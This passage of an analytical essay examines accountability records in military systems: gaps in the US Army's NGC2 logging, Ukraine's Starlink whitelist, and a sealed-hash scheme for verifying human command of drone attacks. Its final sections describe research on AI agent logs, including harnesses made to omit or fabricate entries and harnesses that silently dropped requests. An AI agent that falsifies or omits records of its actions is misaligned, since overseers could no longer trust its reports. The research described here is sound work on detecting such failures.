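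Investigators would also struggle to establish what the commander had approved. The commander authorised an attack on a tank if the coordinates changed after the approval, but on a clinic if they changed before it, in which case the commander perhaps failed to check the map. The log would have to record the target as it appeared on the commander's screen at the time of approval.

Radio recordings, the computers' own system records and the gun crew's notes might fill some of these gaps, and the published excerpts don't rule out that they existed. But a radio recording cannot capture a silent change on a screen. A commander trying to prevent the strike would also have had no log to check for warning signs, such as a supply clerk's account opening target files at night.

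#### Twenty-five serious flaws in one application

The platform hosted third-party applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code. These flaws made a break-in possible, so after the strike on the clinic, investigators would have to consider whether an intruder had used the application to reach the target's data. Without logs, they might never be able to rule that out.

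How much this matters depends on which application it was and how well the platform isolated its applications from one another. The published reports include neither detail. If NGC2 isolated its applications as well as the HACMS helicopter isolated its camera software, serious flaws in a weather application would not threaten an artillery mission.

#### More than 200 unassessed findings in each of three others

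Three more applications each had over 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment. Automated scans flag many problems that turn out to be minor, so these 600 or more findings may not all be serious. But until someone assesses them, a commander cannot know whether the applications are safe to use. If each finding took two hours to assess, 600 would take one person 30 working weeks.

An investigator would also need the exact software versions that were running when the howitzer fired. In November 2025, AXS was due to move from its eighth engineering release to its ninth within weeks. Unless someone keeps the old version and a record of who was using it, investigators may examine software that no longer has the relevant flaw.

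### The replies

Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said that the Army's faster security process had helped the supplier sort through the vulnerabilities and "put mitigations in place" (Collins, 2025, *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*). On 3 October he told Stone that he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities, and that developers had fixed many issues within days or weeks.

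Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said that normal development had already addressed the concerns. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. This is consistent with the memo, because the flaws Chiulli counted were in other companies' applications.

Garciga was in a good position to know, and early tests are meant to find problems like these, but his published remarks are mostly about vulnerabilities in applications. Anduril's reply covers all the concerns, which would include the missing logs, but it doesn't describe a logging system or give the date one started working. It is therefore unclear whether the platform was recording users' actions when the howitzers fired in mid-September.

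Access control, at least, seems to have remained unfinished. Later in October, Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, who oversees the Army's networks, said of identity and access management, "We really want to achieve that." GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2* reports that he was also still asking how to get attribute-based access control. This is more precise than role-based control because it can take account of a user's unit and clearance and the label on each piece of data. Rey may have been talking about the whole Army, but NGC2 depends on the same work.

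### From two prototypes to one data layer

By 2026 the Army was preparing to expand the platform. On 22 June it announced a common data baseline for the 4th and 25th Infantry Divisions. Anduril leads the work, which combines Lattice with Palantir's Foundry and tools from the company Raft, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). Lockheed Martin still leads the overall installation in Hawaii, but it uses Anduril's data layer. Anduril hoped to finish that layer by the end of the year, DefenseScoop (2026) reported.

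A common layer should make investigations easier. Developers need to write an access rule only once, and investigators can follow a target from one division to another without translating between two kinds of record. But if the layer fails to record something, the entry will be missing in both divisions. The Army tentatively aims to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032.

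In May, before the Army's announcement, the 4th Infantry Division practised fighting through cyber and electronic attacks. Officials had promised a full red team for this exercise. A red team could find out whether a stolen account gives access to everything, but the announcement includes no results from the cyber attacks.

The division-level test followed in July at Fort Irwin, California, with soldiers firing blanks across 1,000 square miles of desert. Some of them temporarily lost access to parts of the platform, and others kept whiteboard maps as backups. Both are normal in a large exercise, but they complicate record-keeping. A disconnected tablet has to store its log and send it later, and a decision soldiers make on a whiteboard leaves no digital entry.

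Army leaders then called NGC2 "ready to scale", according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders*. Lawrence (2026) reported that nearly $4 billion for continued development was at stake in the next budget.

#### The audit and the hold on funds

The audit agency reported on 20 August that the Army had no detailed schedule for equipping units after 2027 and no estimate of the whole effort's lifetime cost. The Pentagon accepted both of the agency's recommendations. The auditors examined the Army's development approach, schedule and costs rather than the platform's security, so their silence about the memo does not show whether the Army had fixed the problems.

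GAO reports that the Army considered both prototypes to have "low technical risk". This conflicts less with Chiulli's "very high risk" than it seems to, because the two assessments concern different risks. The Army reasoned that Anduril's prototype continued earlier work, which bears on whether the company could build it, while Chiulli was judging what an intruder or a dishonest user could do with it. GAO also notes that, after an exercise in January and February 2026, Army evaluators listed a review of system vulnerabilities among the subjects for future tests.

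In the final defence bill for 2026, Congress withheld half of the platform's funds until the Army supplied more information, according to Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Seek To Fence Off Half Of NGC2 Funding*. An earlier House text, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* (Garbarino, 2025), called for plans on testing, resilience and encryption. It predates the memo by nine days and does not mention user logs. Encryption would keep an enemy from reading the platform's messages but would not stop an authorised user from changing a target.

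### New logins and continuous scanning

Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, published in August 2026, provides the most detailed public evidence of repairs. An earlier version of the tablet software made soldiers repeatedly enter long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders had the suppliers redesign it so that soldiers log in once while other security controls work in the background.

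This change was probably good, because people who find passwords too burdensome tend to share them. But a tablet that stays logged in may let someone else act under its owner's name. A reasonable compromise would be to require a single login for reading the map and a second confirmation for approving a strike or moving a target.

Security teams now scan software continuously as they add it and while soldiers use it. Officials told Axios that every application goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before it enters the platform. They also said that security had shaped NGC2 from the beginning and had kept some suppliers out. Their account is hard to reconcile with the memo, which reported unassessed applications already running on the platform, but it may accurately describe current practice.

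Scanning is a good remedy for flawed code. DoW OIG (2026), a summary by the Pentagon's inspector general, explains that a scan can confirm whether an update has removed a vulnerability. The summary, which covers the whole department rather than NGC2, finds that organisations repeatedly failed to scan their networks or fix flaws in time. It also warns that attackers can exploit a newly known weakness within hours, so repairs that take weeks may come too late. But a scanner would not detect someone with a valid account moving a target from a tank to a clinic, because the software would be working as designed.

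During recent testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it. This is the best public example of a new control working. It shows that the platform monitors at least some of what its applications do, though not that it records what people do. Quarantine could also create a hazard if it removed the application that displays friendly troops. Gunners would need a warning that the data were missing, because they might mistake an empty map for a clear field of fire.

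| Finding in the memo | Public evidence of a repair |
|---|---|
| Any user could reach everything | A new login and unspecified background controls, but no description of who may do what |
| No log of users' actions | Only Anduril's general statement that the concerns had been addressed |
| 25 high-severity flaws in one application | Garciga's statement that only one application still had vulnerabilities |
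| Over 200 findings in each of three applications | The same statement, plus later accounts of continuous scanning |

### From a prototype to a weapon

The memo is not evidence that American weapons in service lack user logs. Chiulli was assessing a prototype only weeks after the contract award. NGC2 is a command system, and human crews still fired the howitzers. The Army found these problems itself and described them bluntly, and the published excerpts mention no unauthorised firing or known intrusion. The memo is not known to cover the counter-drone system that uses Lattice.

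The memo also cannot have covered the copy of AXS that soldiers received nine days later. Someone may have assessed that version properly before Monday's firing, but public accounts of the exercise describe its delivery and the training without mentioning a security check.

The memo shows that a login alone does not provide adequate access control. The platform could identify authorized users, but the Army could not limit what they saw or find out what they had done. When several weapons take their targets from the same platform, this weakness affects all of them.

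Missing logs are also easy to overlook, because a platform can be fast and easy to use without them, and the Army's accounts of its September exercise concentrate on those two qualities. Somebody has to ask for the records to find the gap. After an exercise, an independent team could pick fire missions at random and try to work out from the platform alone who had marked, changed and approved each target. Observers could keep their own notes for comparison, and a red team could secretly alter a few targets to see whether the investigators noticed.

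The exercises take place anyway, so this would cost little. If the team had reconstructed all 26 September missions, it could have been 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 11 per cent of missions would leave an inadequate record. As with the stand-down trials, getting below 1 per cent would take about 300 successful reconstructions, which is feasible for a division that trains every few weeks. The team would also need assurance that nobody had edited the log, which Gubrud and Altmann's sealed records are meant to provide.

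## Ukraine's register of Starlink terminals

At the start of 2026, Starlink, the satellite internet service Ukraine's army relies on, had no barrier over Ukraine comparable to the login that the US Army's command platform required. Its owner, the private American company SpaceX, did not offer the service in Russia, but terminals that Russian troops had smuggled in worked over Ukrainian territory just as Ukrainian ones did. In February 2026, Ukraine and SpaceX began to allow only terminals on an approved list, a form of operator registration that SpaceX enforces across the whole war.

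A Starlink terminal is a small dish that connects to satellites in low orbit. Both armies have used terminals mainly to send live drone video to commanders. A terminal on a drone also lets a pilot steer the drone from hundreds of kilometres away. The link is hard to jam because the terminal can switch between thousands of moving satellites, as Ukrainska Pravda's *Starlink-enabled drones hitting the rear* (2026) explains.

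Russian units had acquired smuggled terminals by 2023, according to Meduza's *Russia was never supposed to have Starlink* (2026). Ukraine and SpaceX did not act decisively at first, probably because Ukraine's own forces had many more unverified terminals than the Russians. In February 2024 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, said that cutting off Starlink near the front would be "catastrophic" for Ukrainian drone operations.

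The balance changed when Russia began putting terminals on attack drones. Ukrainians found the first of these terminals in wreckage in summer 2025, and by autumn a Russian drone unit was hunting targets 20 to 80 kilometres behind Ukrainian lines. *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis* (Khimich, 2026) reports that a Starlink-controlled drone circled over Kyiv for several hours on 26 January 2026.

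### A speed limit first

On 29 January Fedorov, by then defence minister, reported that his team had contacted SpaceX, which introduced a speed limit for terminals in Ukraine. The Jamestown Foundation and Osborne's *SpaceX, Ukraine Unveil Methods To Prevent Russian Drone Starlink Use* put the limit at 75 km/h. Meduza and Ukrainska Pravda report that a terminal lost its connection after two minutes above 90 km/h. SpaceX may have changed the rule between these accounts.

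The limit was based on speed because SpaceX could measure how fast a terminal was moving but could not yet tell which side it belonged to. A Russian pilot had to stay under the limit to keep the link, which gave the defenders more time to shoot. A 100-kilometre flight takes 40 minutes at 150 km/h but 67 minutes at 90 km/h.

The speed limit also affected some of Ukraine's own bombers and mid-range drones, but not Russian command posts, whose terminals were stationary. Ukraine's sea drones were mostly unaffected because they cruise at about 45 km/h. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the defence minister, described the limit as a temporary step until Ukraine could identify its own terminals.

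### How a terminal gets on the list

Ukraine's cabinet approved the list on 2 February, and registration opened the next day. The channels and limits below come from the ministry's instructions and from UNN's *Starlink Whitelist*.

| User | Where to register | Limit in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian or sole trader | A public service centre, with identity papers | One terminal, or three if the owner brought them along |
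| Business | The government portal Diia, with the company's electronic signature | Ten, or no limit for critical businesses |
| Military unit | DELTA, the armed forces' own information system | None published |

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Countering russian drones* asks applicants for the KIT number from the box, the UTID, which identifies the dish, and the Starlink account number. Owners who lack the KIT number or account number can leave it out. These numbers are useful only if another terminal cannot copy them. SpaceX presumably checks something in the hardware that is harder to copy than a label, but the ministry's instructions do not cover this.

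Civilians could not register through Diia, and owners with several terminals had to bring them to an office. According to Meduza, these rules were meant to stop collaborators from registering terminals remotely for the Russian army. They also caused queues at offices running on backup power because of Russian strikes.

The ministry made registration easier for soldiers, many of whom used terminals that they or volunteers had bought. Some feared that the state would seize these terminals. In *Ukraine rolls out Starlink terminal verification to counter russian aerial terror*, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine promised that soldiers could register a terminal without making it the unit's property or handing over account details. This was sensible, since a soldier who avoided registration would have lost the connection.

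Ukraine compiles the list, and SpaceX permits or blocks each terminal on its network. In *How to complete Starlink verification*, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine declined, on security grounds, to say who would administer the database, how owners could appeal against a block, or whether SpaceX would have access. SpaceX must receive at least the terminals' numbers. UNN reported that Fedorov hoped eventually to send it registration data in real time. It is not publicly known whether the company also receives the owners' names or can tell which terminals are military.

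The first version of the list contained every terminal that owners had submitted by 11.59 p.m. on 3 February. Owners who applied later were told to allow up to 48 hours. Russian military bloggers reported losing service on 4 February, while OSW (2026), a Polish research institute, dates SpaceX's cut-off to 5 February.

### Permitted and banned lists

SpaceX could instead have kept a list of banned terminals and left all the others connected. The main difference is that a terminal nobody has classified works under a banned list but stays off under a permitted list. A banned list therefore tends to let hostile terminals through, while a permitted list tends to cut off friendly ones.

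A banned list works particularly badly against attack drones because investigators often learn a terminal's number from wreckage, after the drone has hit something and the terminal is useless. The number may still help them trace a batch from the same supplier, but Russia can buy terminals elsewhere.

Suppose Ukraine has 100,000 terminals and Russia has 5,000. These figures are invented because neither Ukraine nor SpaceX appears to have published a total. A banned list might include 40 per cent of the Russian terminals and, by mistake, 0.1 per cent of the Ukrainian ones. A permitted list might start with 90 per cent of the Ukrainian terminals and 1 per cent of the Russian ones. Months later it might include 99 per cent of the Ukrainian terminals but also 4 per cent of the Russian ones.

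| List | Ukrainian terminals cut off | Russian terminals still working |
|---|---|---|
| Banned | 100 | 3,000 |
| Permitted, first day | 10,000 | 50 |
| Permitted, months later | 1,000 | 200 |

On the first day in the example, the permitted list cuts off 9,900 more Ukrainian terminals than the banned list and stops 2,950 more Russian ones. It is the better choice only if a working Russian terminal does more harm than disconnecting about 3.4 Ukrainian ones. Fedorov's view may have changed because a Russian terminal mostly carried video to a headquarters in 2024, but by 2026 it could be guiding a bomb. Months later, the threshold falls to about 0.3 because most Ukrainian users have registered.

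Wrongly blocked Ukrainian terminals are also easier to find than wrongly connected Russian ones. A Ukrainian unit that loses its connection complains and gets its terminal listed, so these errors should become rarer. Nobody complains about a Russian terminal that works, so those errors can accumulate until an investigator finds them. A month with few complaints is therefore good evidence that few friendly users are cut off, but it does little to show that no hostile users are connected.

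#### Friendly users without a signal

Some Ukrainian users lost service. The ministry acknowledged that terminals submitted on 4 and 5 February were still waiting, and Meduza reported complaints from soldiers about reconnecting newly registered ones. Beskrestnov said Ukrainian forces had no serious problems, though he was responsible for the issue and so had a reason to play down the difficulties. OSW reported that the vast majority of Ukrainian users had registered in time. Mykola Kalinichenko, who runs the terminal supplier Adaptis, called the first month "chaos" in RBC-Ukraine's *Верифікація Starlink*.

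Delays matter even after the first month. Kalinichenko says that state contracts bring in tens of thousands of terminals every month. If the figure were 30,000 and each terminal waited 48 hours, about 2,000 would be waiting at any time. The wait does little harm if a unit registers its terminals while they are still in a warehouse, as the ministry allows. But a unit that has just lost its only terminal to shelling may need a replacement within the hour.

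A unit without a signal also has to work out whether its terminal is missing from the list, broken, jammed or moving too fast. In February the ministry had no service for checking whether a terminal was listed. A public search page would have helped soldiers but would also have let the enemy check which terminals were still usable. A better solution is to show owners only their own entries after they prove their identity. dev.ua's *The Cabinet of Ministers is preparing new rules for Starlink* described a draft that would let a company request a complete extract of its terminals through Diia.

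### Effects on Russian operations

Most of the evidence that the cut-off hurt Russia comes from Ukraine. Beskrestnov called the consequences a catastrophe for Russian forces at the front, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia used Starlink in strike drones that reached Kyiv*. Vladyslav Voloshyn, a spokesperson for Ukraine's southern forces, said Russia was carrying out fewer attacks with one-way drones in the Zaporizhzhia region and had trouble coordinating infantry assaults. The Record's *Starlink restrictions hit Russian forces as Moscow seeks workarounds* quotes him but gives no counts from before and after. Even with counts, the effect of the list would be hard to separate from that of the speed limit, which SpaceX had introduced only days earlier.

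Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, wrote that the company's steps seemed to have worked, but he was judging his own product. Russian military bloggers are more useful sources on whether the outage happened, because they were admitting their own side's weakness. But they also have an interest in pressing the Russian army for better equipment, which could lead them to exaggerate the damage. Moscow did not publicly acknowledge any disruption.

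Outside analysts found that the cut-off had a limited effect. OSW concluded that it had contributed to worse communications in Russian units, which had to use other methods for several days, but the same report describes Russian forces regaining ground in Kupiansk. Experts interviewed by Al Jazeera for *How does the cutoff of Starlink terminals affect Russia’s moves in Ukraine?* thought it was a setback for drone operators but unlikely to change the course of the war.

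Russian units could also replace Starlink by extending fibre-optic cables towards the front or relaying radio signals from one drone to the next. These methods take more work, and Meduza considers them far less convenient than Starlink. But Ukrainska Pravda reports that Russia had already used drone-to-drone relays to attack a passenger train about 140 kilometres from Kyiv. The register made Starlink harder for Russia to use and probably gave Ukraine some time, but it could not stop drones that used another link.

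### A registered device and an unknown user

Ukrainian authorities report that people have registered terminals on behalf of Russian forces. The SSU, Ukraine's security service, reports more than 1,000 terminals registered this way in a single case. SpaceX would have had no reason to block such a terminal, because its number was on the list under a real person's name. Registration does not show who is using a terminal or for what.

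The registered name can be misleading even when everyone is honest. A volunteer may buy a terminal, register it and give it to a brigade, where a dozen people use it over the following month. Since June 2026, owners have had ten days to report a transfer, according to SUD.UA's *Starlink owners are required to report the transfer of the terminal* (2026), so the register can name the wrong owner for ten days without anyone breaking the rules. If the enemy captures the terminal, its entry stays valid until someone reports the loss.

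The registered owner's name is still useful after a terminal has been misused. If investigators find a listed terminal in the wreckage of a Russian drone, they can ask the owner how it got there, whereas they can trace a smuggled terminal at best to a shop abroad. The prospect of being questioned probably deters some people from registering terminals on behalf of others. But an owner may say, perhaps truthfully, that the terminal was stolen, and investigators cannot use the register to check this.

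Identifying the user requires a further check at the moment of use, such as a physical key tied to a named operator, which Gubrud and Altmann propose for weapons. Limiting what that user may do requires access rights of the kind missing from the US Army's prototype. A Starlink terminal provides only the connection, so a drone still has to authenticate the commands it receives.

The speed limit partly closes this gap because it applies regardless of who registered the terminal. If a hostile terminal gets onto the list but SpaceX still cuts it off at 75 km/h, Russian troops can use it in a command post but not on a fast drone. The limit also restricts honest users. Kalinichenko says that some of his business customers have to stop or slow to 75 km/h whenever they need a connection.

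### Ukraine's list on SpaceX's network

A place on the list does not guarantee a connection. Put simply,

terminal connects = (on the list) AND (within the speed limit) AND (inside the coverage area) AND (network running).

Ukraine compiles the list but does not operate the network that applies the other three conditions. A registered terminal can therefore lose its link because of a decision or a fault in another country.

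On 24 July 2025, before the register existed, Starlink failed worldwide for about two and a half hours, including at the front in Ukraine. SpaceX attributed the outage to its internal software. Neither registration nor a second Starlink terminal could have helped, because any terminal, registered or not, would have depended on the same software. A slower radio link independent of Starlink would have been more useful during the outage.

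The day after the outage, Reuters reported that Musk had ordered a senior SpaceX engineer to cut coverage in part of the Kherson region during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in 2022. Reuters cited three people familiar with the matter, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*. Brovko puts the number of terminals that went offline at a hundred or more. Semafor's *Musk reportedly limited Ukraine’s Starlink access during 2022 counteroffensive* (2025) reports that surveillance drones went dark and long-range artillery units lost a service they used for aiming. The interruption also disrupted a plan to encircle Russian troops in the town of Beryslav, which Ukraine later retook.

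This account rests on unnamed sources, but the technical part is easy to believe, because SpaceX routinely blocks service over Russian territory. The register could make a cut-off more precise. Cutting coverage by area affects everyone there, including hospitals, but if SpaceX can tell which listed terminals are military, it could cut off only those.

#### The restrictions of October 2026

A similar dispute arose over Starshield, the version of Starlink that SpaceX developed for governments. Ukrainian officials and troops began reporting problems on the morning of 14 October 2026, according to Meduza's *Order to restrict Starlink’s operations in Ukraine came from White House* (2026). Military receivers stopped working on fast-moving objects, which complicated strikes in occupied territory and slowed the drones that Ukraine uses to intercept Russian ones. By the next day the receivers worked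 in motion again, but only at speeds up to 160 km/h.

Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*. A senior US official replied that the president had never made such a request, which leaves open whether someone else in the White House did. Musk wrote that the US government owns and controls Starshield, and that the military or the president decides on any limits. If he is right, Ukraine depends on both a foreign government and a company for this service.

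The British defence secretary, Wes Streeting, said his American counterpart had confirmed that access was restored, but that the cause remained unclear (UA.News' *Streeting says Ukraine’s access to Starlink has been restored*). The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, still could not tell on 17 October whether Ukraine could use the service without speed limits. It noted that interceptors chasing jet-powered drones might be affected, according to UNN's *SpaceX restricted Ukraine's access to satellite communications at the borders*.

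In January a speed limit protected Ukraine from Russian drones, but in October a nearly identical one hampered Ukraine's own defences. The value of such a control therefore depends on who sets it and how quickly the affected side can get it changed. Ukrainian officials spent 14 and 15 October calling Washington to find out what had happened. An agreement with SpaceX and the US government could require a stated reason for any restriction and advance notice, which would at least let commanders bring their drones back first.

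### The register in late 2026

The list was still in force at the end of November. 24tv.ua's *В Украине упростили регистрацию Starlink с помощью нового KFV-номера* reports that owners can now use a second serial number, KFV, if they cannot find the KIT number. Individuals can also register at post offices. Other rules have become stricter. An individual may still register three terminals but must now show each one in person. Nova Post, a delivery company that handles registrations, previously accepted a single terminal without seeing it. Companies must have existed for more than a year, which makes it harder to set one up just to register terminals.

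Showing a terminal proves only that the applicant has it that day. Repeated checks would be needed to establish where it is later. A yearly check might be reasonable for a farmer, but recalling terminals from the front would cut off the units that need them most.

Khimich argues that a service freely available to civilians cannot reliably keep out hostile users, so Ukraine must either restrict civilian use or accept the risk of abuse. He is right that no list will exclude every Russian terminal, but Ukraine can do some of each. The register has already restricted civilian use without ending it, and each extra check reduces the number of hostile terminals but adds queues and delays.

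It is harder to say whether the benefits of verification still outweigh those drawbacks. Kalinichenko points out that Russian drones have been hitting petrol stations accurately without Starlink. He nevertheless thinks that verification has saved many lives and that Ukraine should probably keep it for now, though as a supplier he has a commercial interest in how easily people can use terminals. One of his reasons is that Russia is building its own satellite network, Rassvet. Ukrainian military intelligence has publicly estimated that Rassvet can work only in fragments so far. If it becomes reliable, Russian drones will be able to use a network that Ukraine's register doesn't cover and that SpaceX can't shut off.

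## Gubrud and Altmann's proposal for sealed records of each attack

Ukraine's register works because SpaceX can refuse to connect a terminal that is not on the list. Nobody has that kind of control over a state's own weapons. If countries agreed to ban attacks that no person had commanded, each would want to check that the others were complying. But public information often doesn't show how much people were involved in an attack, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

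Gubrud and Altmann (2013) proposed that a state keep a detailed record of each attack by an uncrewed weapon and give inspectors only a hash of it. If somebody later questioned the attack, the state would release the record, and the inspectors could use the hash to tell whether anyone had altered it. The proposal appears in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, which they wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers.

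### Checking the attack instead of the software

The same drone can often attack either under remote control or by itself, depending only on its software. Gubrud and Altmann warn that converting it could be as simple as throwing a software switch. A remotely controlled drone may already have software that recognises vehicles and follows the one its operator marks. It could attack by itself if that software no longer required the operator's input. To rule this out, inspectors would have to show that the program contained no such option, which Gubrud and Altmann consider virtually impossible. They also expect armed forces to find such an inspection far too intrusive.

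Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, adds that a state could upload a different software version soon after the inspectors left. Remote attestation might detect the change, but only if the inspectors had already examined and approved a version for comparison. Altmann quotes the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable".

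A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be much easier to verify, because inspectors can see guns, bomb bays and attachment points under the wings. Altmann thinks it is too late for such a ban, since around 40 countries already have armed drones.

The proposed treaty would allow remotely controlled weapons but require a person to decide on each use of force. It would exempt some close-in defences, such as the American Phalanx system, when people would react too slowly to stop an incoming missile or shell. Even these systems would have to leave the decision to a person for as long as it was safe to do so. After an attack, inspectors would check whether a person had commanded it.

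This approach verifies how a state has used a drone, but not what the drone can do. A state could obey the rule for years while keeping an autonomous mode ready to switch on in a major war. Gubrud and Altmann reply that effective autonomous weapons need extensive testing, which would be hard to conceal. This argument was more convincing in 2013. Armed forces now openly test autonomous navigation, target recognition and swarms, so a state could develop much of the capability for an autonomous attack without hiding anything.

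### How the scheme works

1. The state registers every remotely operated weapon with an international organisation that the treaty creates.
2. The accountable operator and the accountable commander, who may be the same person, carry physical keys with identifying codes. Nobody can operate the weapon without the keys.
3. The console records the video and data on the operator's screen, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the codes from the keys.
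4. The state keeps this record. A "glass box" on the console stores the record's hash and the time of the order to attack. Gubrud and Altmann call the two together a "use of force identifier".
5. Another glass box, on the weapon, detects the shot and stores its time with a hash of the weapon's own data. Immediately after the engagement, the console's box sends it the use of force identifier.
6. Inspectors visit periodically, check that the boxes work and download their contents.
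7. If doubts arise about an attack, the organisation asks for the record, and the state releases the relevant parts.

The box is called "glass" because anyone can study the design of its hardware and software. States can check that the box will not leak their secrets, and inspectors can check that it computes genuine hashes.

The keys would provide a record of who did what, which the US Army's prototype command platform lacked. But an operator can lend a key to a colleague, and Gubrud and Altmann accept that it is difficult to prove who gave a command. The video of the operator's hands would make it harder to hide that someone else had used the key.

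### One engagement

Suppose an armed drone attacks a truck. The times and codes below are invented, and the codes are shortened.

| Time | Event | Entry in a glass box |
|---|---|---|
| 14:03:02.0 | The operator selects the truck | None |
| 14:03:10.0 | The operator orders the attack | Console: b81e…, 14:03:10.0 |
| 14:03:12.6 | The drone fires a missile | Drone: 4c07…, 14:03:12.6 |
| 14:03:14.0 | The console's identifier reaches the drone | Drone: b81e…, 14:03:10.0 |

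The code b81e… is the hash of the console's record, and 4c07… is the hash of the drone's data. On their next visit, the inspectors collect all three entries and learn when the attack took place, but nothing about the truck.

Eight months later, witnesses claim that the truck was carrying farm workers and that nobody was controlling the drone. The organisation requests the console's record and hashes it. If the result is b81e…, the inspectors have the same file that the state sealed at the time of the attack. They can then examine what the operator's screen showed, the codes from the keys and the eight seconds between the selection and the order.

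If an officer replaces the operator's key code with someone else's before releasing the record, the altered file hashes to 93d5…. The inspectors already hold the original file's hash, b81e…, so they know this file is different, and the officer cannot hide the change. The mismatch does not show what changed or whether anyone changed it deliberately, since a damaged disk would have the same effect. A state that wanted to avoid false suspicion would keep several copies of the record.

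A record that was false when it was hashed would still match its hash. But the state would have to falsify it before knowing which attack anyone would question, which is harder than editing one file afterwards.

### When the clocks are wrong

Gubrud and Altmann require the console's time to be earlier than the weapon's, because a command cannot cause a shot that has already happened. In the example, the two times are 2.6 seconds apart. Over a short radio link, the gap might be only 0.4 seconds. If each clock may be wrong by up to 0.5 seconds in either direction, the errors can add up to a full second:

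0.4 − 1.0 ≤ true gap ≤ 0.4 + 1.0

The true gap is therefore between −0.6 and 1.4 seconds. A negative gap would mean that the drone fired before the command, and that the state's software may have added the command afterwards to disguise an autonomous attack. The inspectors could not tell whether this had happened.

The sequence of two events is certain only if the recorded gap between them is larger than the two clock errors combined. For a gap of 0.4 seconds, each clock would have to be accurate to better than 0.2 seconds. Satellite navigation signals can keep clocks far more accurate than that, but armies often jam them. An uncorrected quartz clock that gains 20 seconds in every million would be off by 0.2 seconds in less than three hours.

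A better design would avoid comparing clocks. The console's box would send a short code with the order to attack, and the drone's box would record on its own clock when the code arrived and when the drone fired. In the 2013 design, the identifier reaches the drone only after the engagement, so it shows that the drone and the console were in contact, but not whether the order came before the shot.

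### Drones that crash into their targets

A drone that destroys itself in the attack also destroys its glass box, so Altmann's 2024 article proposes that such drones send their data to the control station immediately before the attack. The station would then compute and store both hashes.

This preserves the data but loses much of the independent evidence. In the original scheme, the record in the drone's box could be checked against the one in the console's box. Here both hashes come from one state-owned station, so anyone who controls it can make them agree. The data also stop before impact. If the drone loses its link while diving behind a building, the record will not show whether its software switched to another target in the last few seconds. Altmann says that the rules for these weapons still need work. The gap matters because both sides in Ukraine use one-way attack drones.

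### Hash chains and missing entries

Suppose the box on a console holds 41 entries, and a technician manages to delete the 17th before the inspectors arrive. The other 40 still match their records. The hash chain described earlier would break at the 18th entry, and recomputing the chain would not fool inspectors who had already collected a later code.

Deleting the last two entries is easier, because the remaining 39 still form a valid chain. Only someone who already holds a later code will notice. A state can therefore remove undetected only the attacks recorded since the codes were last collected. With yearly visits, that could be up to a year of attacks. Altmann suggests that a state could instead send the codes to the treaty organisation over a secure channel. If it did so daily, it could remove only a day's worth.

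Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a similar log for AI agents, programs that carry out computer tasks on their own. The system regularly publishes a code on a public blockchain, where the log's owner cannot change it. In tests, it detected every edit, deletion and reordering, and publishing the codes for 100,000 events cost $2.30.

This protects the integrity of the log, but Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly do not promise that the log is complete. They also cannot guarantee that entries written after an intruder takes over the computer are true. With a weapon, the owner is the party that might want to lie, and the owner controls the computer from the beginning.

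Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that no improvement to the log itself can solve this. Suppose a state's operators command 41 attacks in a month, and the log has 41 entries. In a second version of that month, the same 41 attacks take place, but a drone also carries out a 42nd by itself and leaves no entry. The two logs are identical, so inspectors who read only the log must reach the same verdict in both cases, and can never justifiably conclude that a person commanded every attack. For that, they need a record from an independent source that every attack would have to pass through.

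Showing a violation takes less evidence. One recorded shot with no matching command would be enough, if the record of commands is complete. If the console's box was broken when the shot was fired, the missing command would not prove a violation.

### An experiment with 28 false logs

Zhao cites an experiment by Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, on AI agents that write computer code. A log kept by an agent's own software exposed none of 28 omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software exposed all of them. The experiment did not test weapons.

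Such an agent consists of a language model and a program called a harness, which passes messages between the model and the computer and writes the log. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to one harness and made it falsify its log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs because the harness hashed false entries the same way as true ones.

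A separate program recorded everything that passed between the harness and the model. The researchers compared this record with the harness's own log, counting anything missing from the harness's log as an omission and anything that appeared only there as a fabrication.

This test was easy because the researchers had planted the errors themselves. In a harder test, they fixed the comparison rules before any of the logs existed. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. People looking for alterations in a different set of logs did much worse. Three people examined each log, and a majority of them noticed only 37 per cent of the alterations.

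The researchers also found omissions that nobody had planted. In 19 of 28 runs, an unmodified version of a widely used harness rejected some of the model's requests and logged neither the requests nor the rejections. A drone that rejects an order to stop could leave the same kind of gap in its log without anyone intending to deceive.

In Gubrud and Altmann's scheme, a box on the weapon serves as the outside log. They would let it detect a shot by itself, from a signal that the weapon provides, or both. Only a box with its own sensor would be independent, because a state can alter the weapon's software to fire without sending the signal.

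Dai and colleagues also tested a harness that wrote false information in its log and gave the model the same false information, so the recorded messages contained it too. A separate record of whether each program on the computer had succeeded or failed exposed the falsehood. Similarly, a drone could send its operator a false picture of a tank, and the console would then seal that picture. The records in both glass boxes would match, so investigators would need outside evidence, such as a satellite image or wreckage.

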